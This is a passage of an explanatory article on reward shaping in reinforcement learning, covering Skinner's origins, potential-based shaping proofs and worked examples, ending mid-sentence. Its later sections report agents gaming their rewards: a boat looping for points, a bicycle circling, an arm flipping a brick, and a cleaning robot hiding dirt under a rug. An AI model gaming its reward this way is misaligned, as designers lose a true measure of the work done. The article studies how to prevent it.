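# Reward Shaping: Rewarding an AI for Intermediate Steps, and Whether It Can Then Find Strategies Its Designer Did Not Foresee

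## What is reward shaping, and why do designers reward steps?

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Most tasks have an obvious reward for the final result. *Reward Shaping*, an encyclopedia entry on the technique, gives the examples of a win or a loss in games and profit in finance. A reward that depends only on the final result is an outcome reward. In reward shaping, designers add step rewards to the outcome reward to speed up learning or to steer it. The program receives step rewards before it reaches the goal, for something the designers judge to be progress.

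### A lock with twenty choices

A combination lock can illustrate the basic terms. Opening it takes twenty choices, each left or right, and only one sequence works. The learning program is the agent. Its state is the situation it is in, here the choices it has entered so far, and its actions are left and right. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. An untrained agent's policy is nearly random, and the designer hopes for one that enters the right sequence every time. An episode is one attempt at the lock, from the first choice to the last.

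Suppose that opening the lock earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns anything. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor for each step of delay. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of how developers apply reinforcement learning to large language models, give the standard formula, which written out is

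G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward for the next action, R₂ the reward for the one after it, and γ the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Take γ as 0.9. An agent that makes every choice correctly has a return of 0.9¹⁹ at the start, or about 0.14, because the reward comes nineteen steps after the first choice. After ten right choices the figure is 0.9⁹, about 0.39, and before the last choice it is 1. A value function gives numbers of this kind: the return an agent can expect from a given state onward. They depend on the policy as well as the state, since an agent that tosses a coin for the last choice can expect only 0.5 at that point. An optimal policy is one that earns the highest expected return. With a discount factor below 1, a quick route to the reward beats a slow one.

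None of this helps an agent that has never earned a reward. It first has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, which researchers call exploration. CeSIA's *Specification Gaming*, a chapter in a textbook by a French AI safety centre, separates the exploration problem, finding a sequence of actions that leads to a reward, from the learning problem, remembering that sequence and adapting it to similar situations. The lock is mainly an exploration problem, because an agent that has opened it once need only repeat what it did. Random choices produce the right sequence with probability (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 attempts on average, and after that many attempts there is still a 37 per cent chance that the lock has never opened. Until it opens, every attempt earns zero, even one with nineteen right choices out of twenty, so the agent cannot tell from the reward whether it is getting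 closer.

A sparse reward is an outcome reward so rare that an untrained agent almost never receives it. CeSIA's example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to make many exact moves to reach a key. The same difficulty arises with language models. In the usual set-up that Yang and colleagues describe, each action is the next fragment of text, and the only reward comes at the end, for instance for a correct final answer. They note that the probability of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the chain of reasoning. In the lock example, ten more choices would multiply the expected number of attempts by 1,024.

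If the designer adds step rewards, each right choice earns a reward at once. A wrong choice ends the attempt. The agent repeats the choices that have earned rewards and guesses at the first step it has not solved. Half of its guesses are right, so it needs two guesses per step on average, or 40 for the whole lock. Those guesses take about 21 attempts on average, because a right guess lets the same attempt continue to the next step. A lock with ten more steps would need only about 20 more guesses.

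Step rewards help the agent here without making it more capable, because the designer already knows the combination and reveals it one choice at a time. Nobody can reward the right choice at each of twenty steps without knowing what it is, and a designer who knows that could simply enter the sequence. In practical tasks, designers usually have only partial knowledge. An engineer who could not write down the motor commands for walking can still tell whether a robot is upright or has fallen over, and can reward it for being upright. Reward shaping is useful in such cases, where people recognise progress better than they can produce it. It also passes the designer's mistakes on to the agent, and CeSIA warns that badly chosen shaping rewards can leave an agent performing worse.

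### From pigeons to robots

The word "shaping" comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals by reinforcing successive approximations of a desired behaviour. The trainer rewards a rough version first, then closer versions, until the animal does the whole thing. Skinner had studied this gradual method in his 1938 book, using equipment that delivered the rewards automatically. In *A day of great illumination*, Peterson (2004) dates the first time Skinner shaped a response by hand to 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis. Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* describes how Skinner, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman taught a pigeon there to use its beak to swat a small wooden ball down a miniature bowling alley.

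The term first appeared in print in 1951, in an article by Skinner on how to teach animals. To make a dog hold its head high, he told readers to sight a horizontal line on the wall and reward the dog whenever its head rose above it. Once it did so often, they should "raise your sights slightly" and reward only the greater height. The magazine *LOOK* then brought him a young Dalmatian called Agnes and asked him to make her run up a wall. Skinner taped stripes to the wall, rewarded jumps to higher and higher stripes, and had her running up it within twenty minutes. He had meant the stripes only to guide his own eye, but Peterson suspects that Agnes learned to treat them as targets.

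Skinner considered whether such a method produces anything new. In a passage from Chapter 6 of *Science and Human Behavior*, quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he compared conditioning to sculpture, in which the finished figure may look entirely new but can be traced back to the original lump of clay in stages as small as one likes. Although bowling was new to the pigeon, Skinner already had the game in mind and chose each approximation to lead to it.

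Robotics researchers adopted both the word and the method in the 1990s. In *Robot Shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) used reinforcement learning to train simulated and real robots towards a target behaviour defined beforehand. They reported the best results when the training strategy matched the structure of the behaviour to be learned, which again requires a trainer who knows that structure. *Incremental Robot Shaping* (Urzelai, Floreano and colleagues, including Dorigo and Colombetti) likens the procedure to training a laboratory animal and treats the program that issues the rewards as a high-level specification of the desired behaviour. A trained robot can therefore fall short of what its makers wanted either because it failed to learn the lesson or because it learned correctly but, in the paper's words, "has not been taught the right thing".

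*Interaction and Intelligent Behavior* (Matarić, 1994) measured more directly what step rewards add. Up to four small wheeled robots with grippers had to find pucks and carry them to a home region. Matarić programmed four behaviours: wandering, homing, moving away from other robots, and resting. The robots had to learn which one to use in each of sixteen conditions, such as carrying a puck at night with another robot nearby. She compared three sets of rewards, running twenty fifteen-minute trials with each.

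| What the robots received rewards for | Share of the correct policy learned |
|---|---|
| Dropping a puck at home | at most 1/3 |
| Several events, including grasping a puck and dropping it at home, with penalties for events such as dropping one elsewhere | at least 1/2 |
| The same events, plus progress towards home with a puck and away from nearby robots | at least 2/3 |

The gap between the top row and the others is hard to interpret, because the robots with the single reward also used a different learning algorithm. The lower two rows share an algorithm, so the comparison between them is cleaner, although the progress measures also ended any behaviour that was making no progress. A robot's score measured its agreement with a "correct" policy that Matarić had worked out by hand and tested against alternatives. In two conditions the robots' preferences kept shifting because several behaviours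 worked equally well. An equally good choice that differed from hers would still have counted against the robot.

Machine shaping also departed from Skinner's practice of withdrawing early rewards as training went on. Once Agnes could reach the second stripe, she got no more meat for reaching the first. Many reward functions keep rewarding early steps throughout training. *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, a paper on training a simulated two-legged walker, describes earlier shaping functions as static, meaning that the additional rewards do not vary with the agent's experience, and explores dynamic ones instead. A static step reward remains part of the return, so the policy with the highest return may be one that keeps collecting it. A simulated bicycle that was rewarded for heading towards its goal ended up riding in circles. Potential-based shaping, a later method, balances the step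 rewards so that such detours gain nothing.

### The kinds of step reward

Designers can reward steps in several ways, and each requires different knowledge. A distance reward is given to the agent for getting closer to the goal. Matarić's homing measure rewarded a robot carrying a puck for approaching home, penalised it for moving away, and gave it nothing for standing still. Without a penalty for moving away, an agent can accumulate reward by going back and forth. The designer also needs a measure of distance that suits the task. In a maze, a reward based on straight-line distance to the exit may lead the agent into a dead end instead of the corridor that leads out.

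To reward milestones, a designer needs a list of steps toward the goal rather than a measure of progress. For example, the agent receives a reward the first time it picks up a key, and nothing for picking it up again in the same episode. With a repeated bonus, the agent receives a reward every time the event occurs, as when a robot is rewarded for each puck it grasps. This suits tasks where the agent can repeat the event only by doing more useful work. If the agent can repeat the event without getting any closer to the goal, it can keep collecting reward that way.

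Penalties subtract reward for unwanted behaviour. Matarić's robots lost reward for dropping a puck away from home, and Yang and colleagues describe schemes that penalise a language model's answer once it exceeds a set length, more heavily the further it overruns. A penalty can leave the agent more freedom than a list of milestones, because the designer names only what to avoid. That freedom depends on how broad the penalty is. In the lock, penalising every wrong choice would specify the combination as completely as rewarding every right one.

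The designer can also have a judge, either a person or a trained model, grade each step. Process reward models do this for the written reasoning of language models. The designer then doesn't have to write a formula for progress in advance, and the judge can give credit to a step the designer never listed. But the judge has to recognise that the step is good, and an unfamiliar approach may look like a mistake until it succeeds.

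Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off between sparse rewards, which are simple to specify and leave room for behaviour that nobody prescribed, and frequent rewards, which guide the agent more closely but take more work to design. Suppose the lock has a second combination, unknown to the designer, that opens it in twelve choices. An agent with only the outcome reward would find the short combination about once in 4,096 random attempts, long before it was likely to find the designer's combination. An agent with the designer's step rewards would open the lock in about 21 attempts but never find the short combination, because its attempt would end at the first choice where the two sequences differ. If wrong choices went unrewarded but did not end the attempt, the agent could still find the short combination, but it would have to give up step rewards to try it. Real tasks seldom come with a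 list of their solutions, so a designer usually cannot tell whether such a shortcut exists.

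## Which step rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

A designer who cannot list every route to the goal needs step rewards that keep the best behaviour the same, even when it follows a route the designer did not foresee. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified a family of such rewards. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential, that represents how promising the state is. For each move, the agent receives the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. The paper proves that adding these step rewards leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, even if the potentials are badly wrong.

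### A loop worth more than the goal

Suppose a task has three states: A, B and a goal. The agent starts at A and can only move from there to B. From B it can go back to A or on to the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. An agent that goes straight to the goal has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and an agent that moves between A and B forever has a return of 0.

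Suppose the designer wants to encourage the move to B and adds a bonus of 3 each time the agent enters it. The shuttling agent collects the bonus on its first move, its third, its fifth and so on, for a return of

3 + 3(0.9)² + 3(0.9)⁴ + … = 3 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8

An agent that finishes collects the bonus once and then the discounted 10, for a return of 12. With this bonus, the optimal policy never reaches the goal. The simulated bicycle that rode in circles had found a loop of this kind. With a bonus of 2, finishing is still slightly better than looping, but looping becomes better once the bonus exceeds about 2.1.

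If the designer instead uses potentials of 0 for A, 3 for B and 0 for the goal, moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. Leaving B in either direction loses 3, because A and the goal both have potential 0. On a round trip from A, the 3 lost on the return step is discounted to 2.7, so the trip gains nothing. Reaching the goal through B earns 2.7 + 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 9, the same as without any step rewards.

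| Rewards | Return from looping for ever | Return from finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 at the goal | 0 | 9 |
| The same, plus 2 for each entry into B | 10.5 | 11 |
| The same, plus 3 for each entry into B | 15.8 | 12 |
| The same, plus potential-based step rewards | 0 | 9 |

The discount factor in the formula is necessary. If the agent gained the full 3 for entering B and lost 3 for leaving it, every round trip would give it a net reward of 0.3, because the loss comes one step after the gain and is therefore discounted.

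### Why the step rewards cancel

The formula for the step reward on a move from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the potential function and γ the discount factor. Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The step rewards, discounted like any other rewards, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

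Multiplying out the brackets gives

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + … + γⁿΦ(sₙ)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. If G is the return without step rewards and G′ the return with them, then

G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare this with a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed to move an object depends only on where it starts and ends.

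The agent can't affect Φ(s₀), because it doesn't choose its starting state. The other remaining term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), is zero if the episode stops in a state with potential zero. In an episode that never stops, it shrinks towards zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. In the example, the shift is zero because A has potential 0. If the designer had given A a potential of 1, the return would be −1 for looping and 8 for finishing, still a difference of 9.

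In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, university lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) notes that this shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. For example, a policy whose return is 1 below the best without shaping is still 1 below the best when shaping is added.

Klassen also sets out a version of the proof that works on single actions. It uses the Q-value of an action in a state, which is the return an agent can expect if it takes that action and then carries on with a given policy. For the optimal policy, Q-values obey the Bellman equation:

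Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The letter E stands for an average over the states that might come next, R is the immediate reward, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore subtracts Φ(s) from the Q-value of every action in state s, so the best action stays the same.

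### What happens with any other step reward

Ng and colleagues also showed the converse, that any other added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. The failure need not occur in every task, so a designer who knows the task may be able to use other rewards safely. For example, the bonus of 2 is not based on a potential, since the agent gains by entering B and loses nothing by leaving, yet finishing remains the best policy. If the reward for reaching the goal were 5 instead of 10, the same bonus would make looping worth 10.5 and finishing only 6.5.

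Jenner and colleagues explain that the original converse applies to a designer who knows nothing about which moves are possible. Designers usually know something, for instance that a robot on a grid cannot jump from one corner to another. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition for many designers with such partial knowledge. Their condition is that whenever two different states could follow the present one, different actions could lead to them. A grid with walls in unknown places meets this condition.

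With full knowledge of the environment, the choice of safe rewards becomes wider. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the exact condition. There must be some function Ψ such that, for every state s and action a,

E[R₂ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

where R₂ is the new reward, and the two sides must be equal for precisely those actions that were optimal under the old reward. Ψ acts as the value function of the new task. For the bonus of 2, the values 11 for A, 10 for B and 0 for the goal satisfy the condition. At B, going on gives exactly 10, and going back gives 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which is less. With a bonus of 3, the value of A rises to 12, going back gives 10.8, and the condition fails. A designer can only check the condition by knowing which actions are optimal already, and that is usually what the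 training is supposed to find out. Potentials need no such check.

### End states, time limits and changing potentials

The potentials cancel only if the agent loses each state's potential when it leaves that state. If the episode ends in a state, the agent never leaves and keeps that state's potential. Suppose B also has a side exit that ends the episode with a reward of 8. From A, the side exit is worth 7.2, less than the 9 from the goal. If the designer gives the side exit a potential of 5 and the goal a potential of 0, the agent gains an extra 0.9² × 5 = 4.05 by taking the side exit. This raises the side exit's return from A to 11.25, so the agent now does better by taking it than by going to the goal.

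Some versions of the mathematics avoid this by treating an end state as one the agent never leaves. The formula then subtracts (1 − γ)Φ from the reward on every further step, and the discounted subtractions add up to exactly the potential the agent received. Training programs normally stop the episode instead, so these subtractions never happen, and the designer has to set the potential of every end state to zero.

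Marek Grześ extended the theory to episodes of finite length in 2017, and Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the potential must also be zero wherever a time limit cuts an episode off. If B has a potential of 20 and every episode stops after three moves, an agent that goes from A to B, back to A and to B again gets a return of 0.9³ × 20, or about 14.6. Finishing still earns 9, so the agent does best by moving back and forth instead. If the program counts the last state's potential as zero, whichever state it is, the loop's return is 0 again.

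Potentials may also change during training, for example as the designer learns more about the task. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the optimal policies survive if the step reward is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t + 1 the time at which it arrives in s′. The number the agent pays on leaving a state is then the same number it received on entering, even if the designer has revised the potential in the meantime. A program that looked up the new potential of the old state would break the cancellation.

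Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method in 2003 to potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. A designer can then express advice such as "at B, go on". The term left over at the start of the sum is now −Φ(s, a), which varies by action, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back when it compares actions. In the example without the side exit, going on from B is worth 10, and going back and finishing later is worth 8.1. If the designer recommends going on by giving that action a potential of 3, its shaped value drops to 7. An agent that doesn't add the 3 back will return to A, against the designer's advice.

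### The same effect from different starting values

Many learning programs keep a table of estimated Q-values and correct an entry after each move. The best-known correction rule, Q-learning, is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the error, the difference between what the move turned out to be worth and what the table predicted. The learning rate α determines how much of the error the program corrects in each update.

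Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners, one that receives potential-based step rewards and one that receives none but starts with each state's potential added to every table entry for that state. He proved that if both go through the same experiences, their tables always change by identical amounts.

In the three-state task, suppose the learner with step rewards starts with every estimate at zero, while the other starts with 3 for each action at B and zero for the move from A. On the first move, from A to B, both have an error of 2.7. This is the step reward for the first learner and 0.9 × 3 for the other, whose estimate at B is 3. With a learning rate of 0.5, both raise their estimate for the move from A by 1.35. If they then go back to A, the error for both is 0.9 × 1.35 − 3 = −1.785. The −3 is the step reward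 for the first learner, and for the other it comes from subtracting its starting estimate at B.

The two tables always differ by the potential of the state, which is the same for every action in that state. Most programs choose actions by comparing the entries for one state, so the difference doesn't affect their choices. Wiewiora's proof covers the greedy rule, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, and the two most popular rules that include some exploration.

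Fixed potentials therefore work like first guesses that guide the agent's early attempts until experience overwrites them, whereas a repeated bonus keeps adding to the return. Wiewiora concluded that when a task has a manageable number of states, designers might as well set the starting values and leave the rewards alone. Potentials remain useful when the values aren't stored in a table, as with a neural network, whose starting estimates are hard to set by hand. Müller and Kudenko point out that potentials that change over time still preserve the optimal policies, but that no choice of starting values reproduces their effect on learning.

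### Advice that does not come as a potential

People find it easier to say "reward every move to the right" than to write a consistent potential for every state. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such advice into potentials. The program treats the advice, with its sign reversed, as a second reward. While it learns the task, it also learns a second table of values from this reward and uses that table as a changing potential over states and actions. Once the table's values settle, the step reward from the formula equals the original advice. They claimed that the optimal policy stays the same as long as the second table starts at zero.

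*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), by Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues including Harutyunyan, showed that the claim is false. The original proof corrected for the potential's initial value, zero, at every step, which is right only for the first move of training. After that, the leftover term is the potential's current value, which is no longer zero and differs between actions.

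The test used a two-by-two grid, where the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and the adviser rewarded every move away from it. Across 50 runs, the learner using the 2015 method did not settle on the shortest route, and more exploration did not help. The fault had not shown up in the earlier experiments, on a larger grid and on balancing a pole on a cart, because they had used only good advice.

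Adding back the current potential restored the guarantee but removed the benefit of the advice. With good advice on the small grid, the corrected learner learned more slowly than one with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues trace this to the second table, whose entries for advised actions keep falling as the advice comes in. The correction uses the latest and lowest entry, while the earlier step rewards used higher ones, so it makes the advised actions look worse than they are.

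Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping, keeps the advice out of the rewards. The agent learns its estimates for the task from the original reward. When it chooses an action, it adds a separate estimate of how well the action follows the advice, with a weight that declines from 1 to 0. Once the weight reaches 0, the agent acts on the task estimates alone. This method found the shortest route on the small grid despite the bad advice, and with good advice it learned faster than the unaided agent on the larger grid and the pole. However, Behboudian and colleagues tuned the rate of decline to the quality of the advice, which a designer cannot do without knowing whether the advice is good. On the small grid, the weight reached 0 after 5 episodes for the bad adviser and after 50 for the good one.

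### Exploration bonuses in a harder game

Researchers have applied the same ideas to bonuses that a program generates for itself, such as a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. These bonuses depend on the agent's whole history, and an agent can pursue them and neglect the task. One group of methods gives the agent the bonuses, then cancels them on the last step of the episode or after a fixed delay. Because later rewards are discounted, the penalty has to be larger than the bonus it cancels. With a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from a thousand steps earlier requires a penalty of about 23,000.

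Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested such methods, along with Behboudian and colleagues' declining advice weight, in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with sparse rewards. All of them had worked in simpler environments, but none did better here than the plain exploration bonus, which isn't guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged.

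Forbes and colleagues' own method drops the requirement that the bonuses cancel. It keeps separate estimates of future reward from the game and future bonuses, and reduces a bonus only if it would lift a worse action above the best one, by just enough to prevent that. By this standard the bonus of 2 for entering B could stay, but a bonus of 3 would need trimming. They proved that the method allows safe rewards that no potential function can express, and they report better performance in *Montezuma's Revenge* than with the plain bonus. But the proof assumes that the true values of actions are known, while a real agent uses estimates that are unreliable early in training, when the bonuses matter most.

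Step rewards that change during training are now common. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods that adapt their rewards, including human feedback, novelty bonuses and rewards supplied by large AI models. The paper examines which guarantees still hold under modern training techniques. One such technique is the replay buffer, a store of past moves from which the program learns repeatedly. If the potentials have changed since the program stored a move, the move's old step reward may no longer cancel against the new ones. According to Bahrpeyma, it is still an open question how quickly the rewards can change before the learner becomes unstable.

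### Slow learning and missed optima

The theorem puts no limit on how long learning takes. The ideal potential of a state is its value under the optimal policy. In the three-state task, that means 9 for A, 10 for B and 0 for the goal. After shaping, both moves on the way to the goal earn 0, and going back to A earns −1.9 immediately, so the agent can recognise the mistake without waiting for the end. But a designer who knows these values has already solved the task, as with the lock, so in practice designers use estimates. Klassen describes a potential that Ng and his co-authors chose for a grid where four moves in five go in the intended direction. They based it on the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8.

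Even the ideal potential can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko gave it to an agent on a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the starting estimates. With all estimates at −1, or all at 1, the agent had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. With estimates of 0, it improved quickly but took much longer to become steady, and starting at 0.01 fixed this. When the estimates start too high, each action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all. When they start too low, the first action it tries looks good, even if it leads the wrong way.

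Discounting can also give a step reward the wrong sign. With a discount factor of 0.99, a move from a state with potential 100 to one with potential 101 earns 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01, a small penalty for making progress. Any potential that varies smoothly has this fault somewhere. If all the potentials are negative, small steps backwards earn a reward instead.

Müller and Kudenko correct a mismatch with the starting estimates by adding a constant to every potential except those of end states. This changes the reward for all ordinary moves by a fixed amount and preserves the designer's preferences between states. It can also make all end states look attractive, or all of them unattractive, because their potentials must stay at zero. Multiplying the potentials by a larger number doesn't solve the problem either. In a task that gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with estimates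 that start at 0, the potentials must lie between 0 and 1 to give the right signal at the end.

Results on more complex machines have been modest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares potential-based rewards with ordinary step rewards for teaching a humanoid robot to walk. The potential-based rewards made learning only slightly faster, but the results depended less on how large the designer made the rewards.

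The theorem also does not guarantee that training ends at the optimum. Consider the three-state task with the side exit again, and a learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate. Giving B a potential of 3 is equivalent to starting with an estimate of 3 for each action there. If the learner takes the side exit first and earns 8, its estimate for that action rises above 3 while the others stay where they are, so it never tries the goal. If B has a potential of 12 instead, earning 8 lowers the estimate for the side exit below the others. The learner then tries the other actions, finds the goal, which earns 10, and keeps choosing it. The goal is optimal under both potentials, but this learner reaches it only when the potential is 12. Wiewiora describes the problem more generally: if the starting values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the size of the task to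 find a goal at all. Strategies the designer did not foresee also keep their place in the ranking, but the agent can miss them in the same way.

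## Why do agents collect step rewards and miss the goal?

An agent usually collects step rewards and misses the goal because this earns more reward than doing the task. Researchers call it specification gaming, or reward hacking, when an agent earns the reward as written without doing what the designer wanted. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, object that both terms unfairly blame the agent, which has correctly optimised a flawed reward. The flaw is usually either that the agent can collect a step reward repeatedly or in place of the goal, or that the designer has described the step wrongly, so that something useless counts as progress.

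### Rewards that an agent can keep collecting

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. In a passage Klassen quotes, they report that they first rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. When the goal is far away, a bicycle circling at a radius of 20 metres gets about 40 metres closer during one half of each lap and 40 metres further away during the other. It was rewarded for the first half and not punished for the second, so it could collect more reward on every lap.

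A penalty for moving away from the goal would have removed the incentive to ride in circles. Potential-based shaping includes such a penalty, so the agent riding the bicycle would have gained reward on the first half of each lap and lost it on the second.

Ng and colleagues traced several well-known faults of this kind to step rewards that are not based on a potential. In one of their examples, designers rewarded a soccer robot for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer. The robot kept touching the ball, since each touch earned a reward whether or not it led to anything. If the designers had given possession a potential, the robot would have gained reward when it won the ball and lost that reward when it lost the ball, so repeated taps would have earned nothing.

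OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. Its agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle, timing each lap to hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored 20 per cent more than human players on average. According to OpenAI, no boat could have scored as much by completing the course normally.

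The points were the whole reward in this game, although Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity*, treat the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. If OpenAI had replaced the points with potential-based step rewards and nothing else, every policy would have had the same return, and the agent would have had no reason to race. The designer also needs to add an outcome reward for finishing. The potential can then rise along the course, and a boat that circles a lagoon gains nothing because it keeps returning to the same potential.

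An agent can also miss the goal because pursuing it would mean giving up a step reward. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. With a reward only for stacked bricks, the arm never learned the full task, so they added smaller rewards, such as 0.125 for having the fingers around the brick and 0.25 for having lifted it, against 1 for having stacked it. The arm earned these amounts at every step of a 150-step episode while the condition held. In one failed attempt, the arm did not stack the bricks because it would have lost the grasping reward before it began earning the stacking reward.

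Some invented figures show how that can happen. Suppose the arm has lifted the brick with 100 steps left, and rewards are not discounted. If it holds on, it earns 25. If it tries to stack, it earns nothing for ten steps, then 90 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Trying earns more on average only if it succeeds more than 28 per cent of the time. The best arms that Popov and colleagues trained stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials, but an unskilled arm would rarely succeed. The reward for holding on therefore keeps it from practising, even though stacking would earn more once it had the skill. If the reward for holding the brick came from a potential instead, the arm would gain that reward once on lifting the brick, lose it on letting go, and earn nothing by waiting in between.

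### Steps with the wrong description

The same project produced a well-known example of a wrong description. Popov and colleagues wanted to reward the arm for grasping the brick, but an earlier version of the program calculated this reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm flipped the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues describe the reward as the height of the brick's bottom face. Flipping the brick raises that face, so the arm could earn the reward without the much harder job of picking up the brick and placing it on the other one. The final version tests whether the brick is at least three centimetres above the table, which Popov and colleagues assumed was possible only if the arm was holding it.

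Krakovna and colleagues suggest describing a stacked brick more fully, by requiring that its top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. A person asked to stack bricks would take both conditions for granted. Giving the reward only once would not have helped, because the agent earned even the first reward for the wrong behaviour.

Potential-based shaping does help if the wrong description affects only the step rewards. Suppose stacking earns 5 and ends the episode, the discount factor is 0.9, and every other step that leaves the bottom face high earns 1. The arm can flip the brick in one step, or lift it in one step and stack it in the next. The returns are

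- flipping the brick and leaving it there: 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10
- lifting and stacking: 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5

If the designer uses the same mistaken measure as a potential, any state with the bottom face high has a potential of 1, except the end state, which has 0. Flipping then earns 0.9, and each later step costs 0.1, because the potential shrinks by the discount factor while the brick lies there. The returns become

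- flipping the brick and leaving it there: 0.9 − 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0
- lifting and stacking: 0.9 + 0.9 × (5 − 1) = 4.5

Stacking is now the better policy, but the description is still wrong and can slow the arm's learning. Flipping and lifting both earn 0.9 on the first step, so an untrained arm has no immediate reason to lift. If it explores too little, it may go on flipping bricks and never find out that stacking earns more.

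Potential-based shaping can't correct a mistake in the outcome reward. If the designer had defined the goal itself as a high bottom face, flipping would be optimal even without shaping, and the theorem guarantees that it would stay optimal under any choice of potentials.

### A cleaning robot that hid the dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) deliberately built a task with such a mistake. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, with a bin in one cell and dirt in four. It can pick up one piece of dirt at a time and take it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A sensor counts a covered cell as clean. The robot's reward is the change in the number of cells that count as clean, so each piece of dirt earns 1 as soon as the robot covers it or picks it up. Taking the dirt to the bin earns nothing more.

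Osei added potential-based step rewards for approaching the nearest dirt, or for approaching the bin when the robot was already carrying dirt. These rewards were a sound guide to doing the job properly, but potential-based rewards cannot change which policies are optimal, so they could not make delivering dirt to the bin worth more than putting it under a rug.

| Policy | Cells that counted as clean, out of 24 | Pieces of dirt delivered, out of 4 |
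|---|---|---|
| Written by hand to cover dirt | 24.0 | 0 |
| Written by hand to deliver dirt | 23.9 | 3.6 |
| Learned from the sensor reward | 23 | 0 |
| Learned with penalties and demonstrations | 23 | 2 |

Averaged over 20 random layouts, the results for the hand-written policies show that the sensor reward is nearly the same for hiding dirt as for removing it. The learned policies come from a single layout. After 500 training episodes of 40 steps each, the robot trained with only the sensor reward and the shaping covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none.

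Osei then subtracted 2 from the reward whenever the robot covered dirt, and 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Covering a piece now lost 1 overall. The new robot covered nothing and delivered two pieces. It also trained for 800 episodes, and half of every batch of training data came from demonstrations of proper cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and performance fell back towards the first robot's. The penalties alone therefore do not seem to have been enough, and the comparison does not show how much they contributed.

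The two penalties cover every way of earning the sensor reward without a delivery. Each piece of dirt that leaves the sensor's count ends up under a rug, in the bin or still in the robot's grip, which gives the identity
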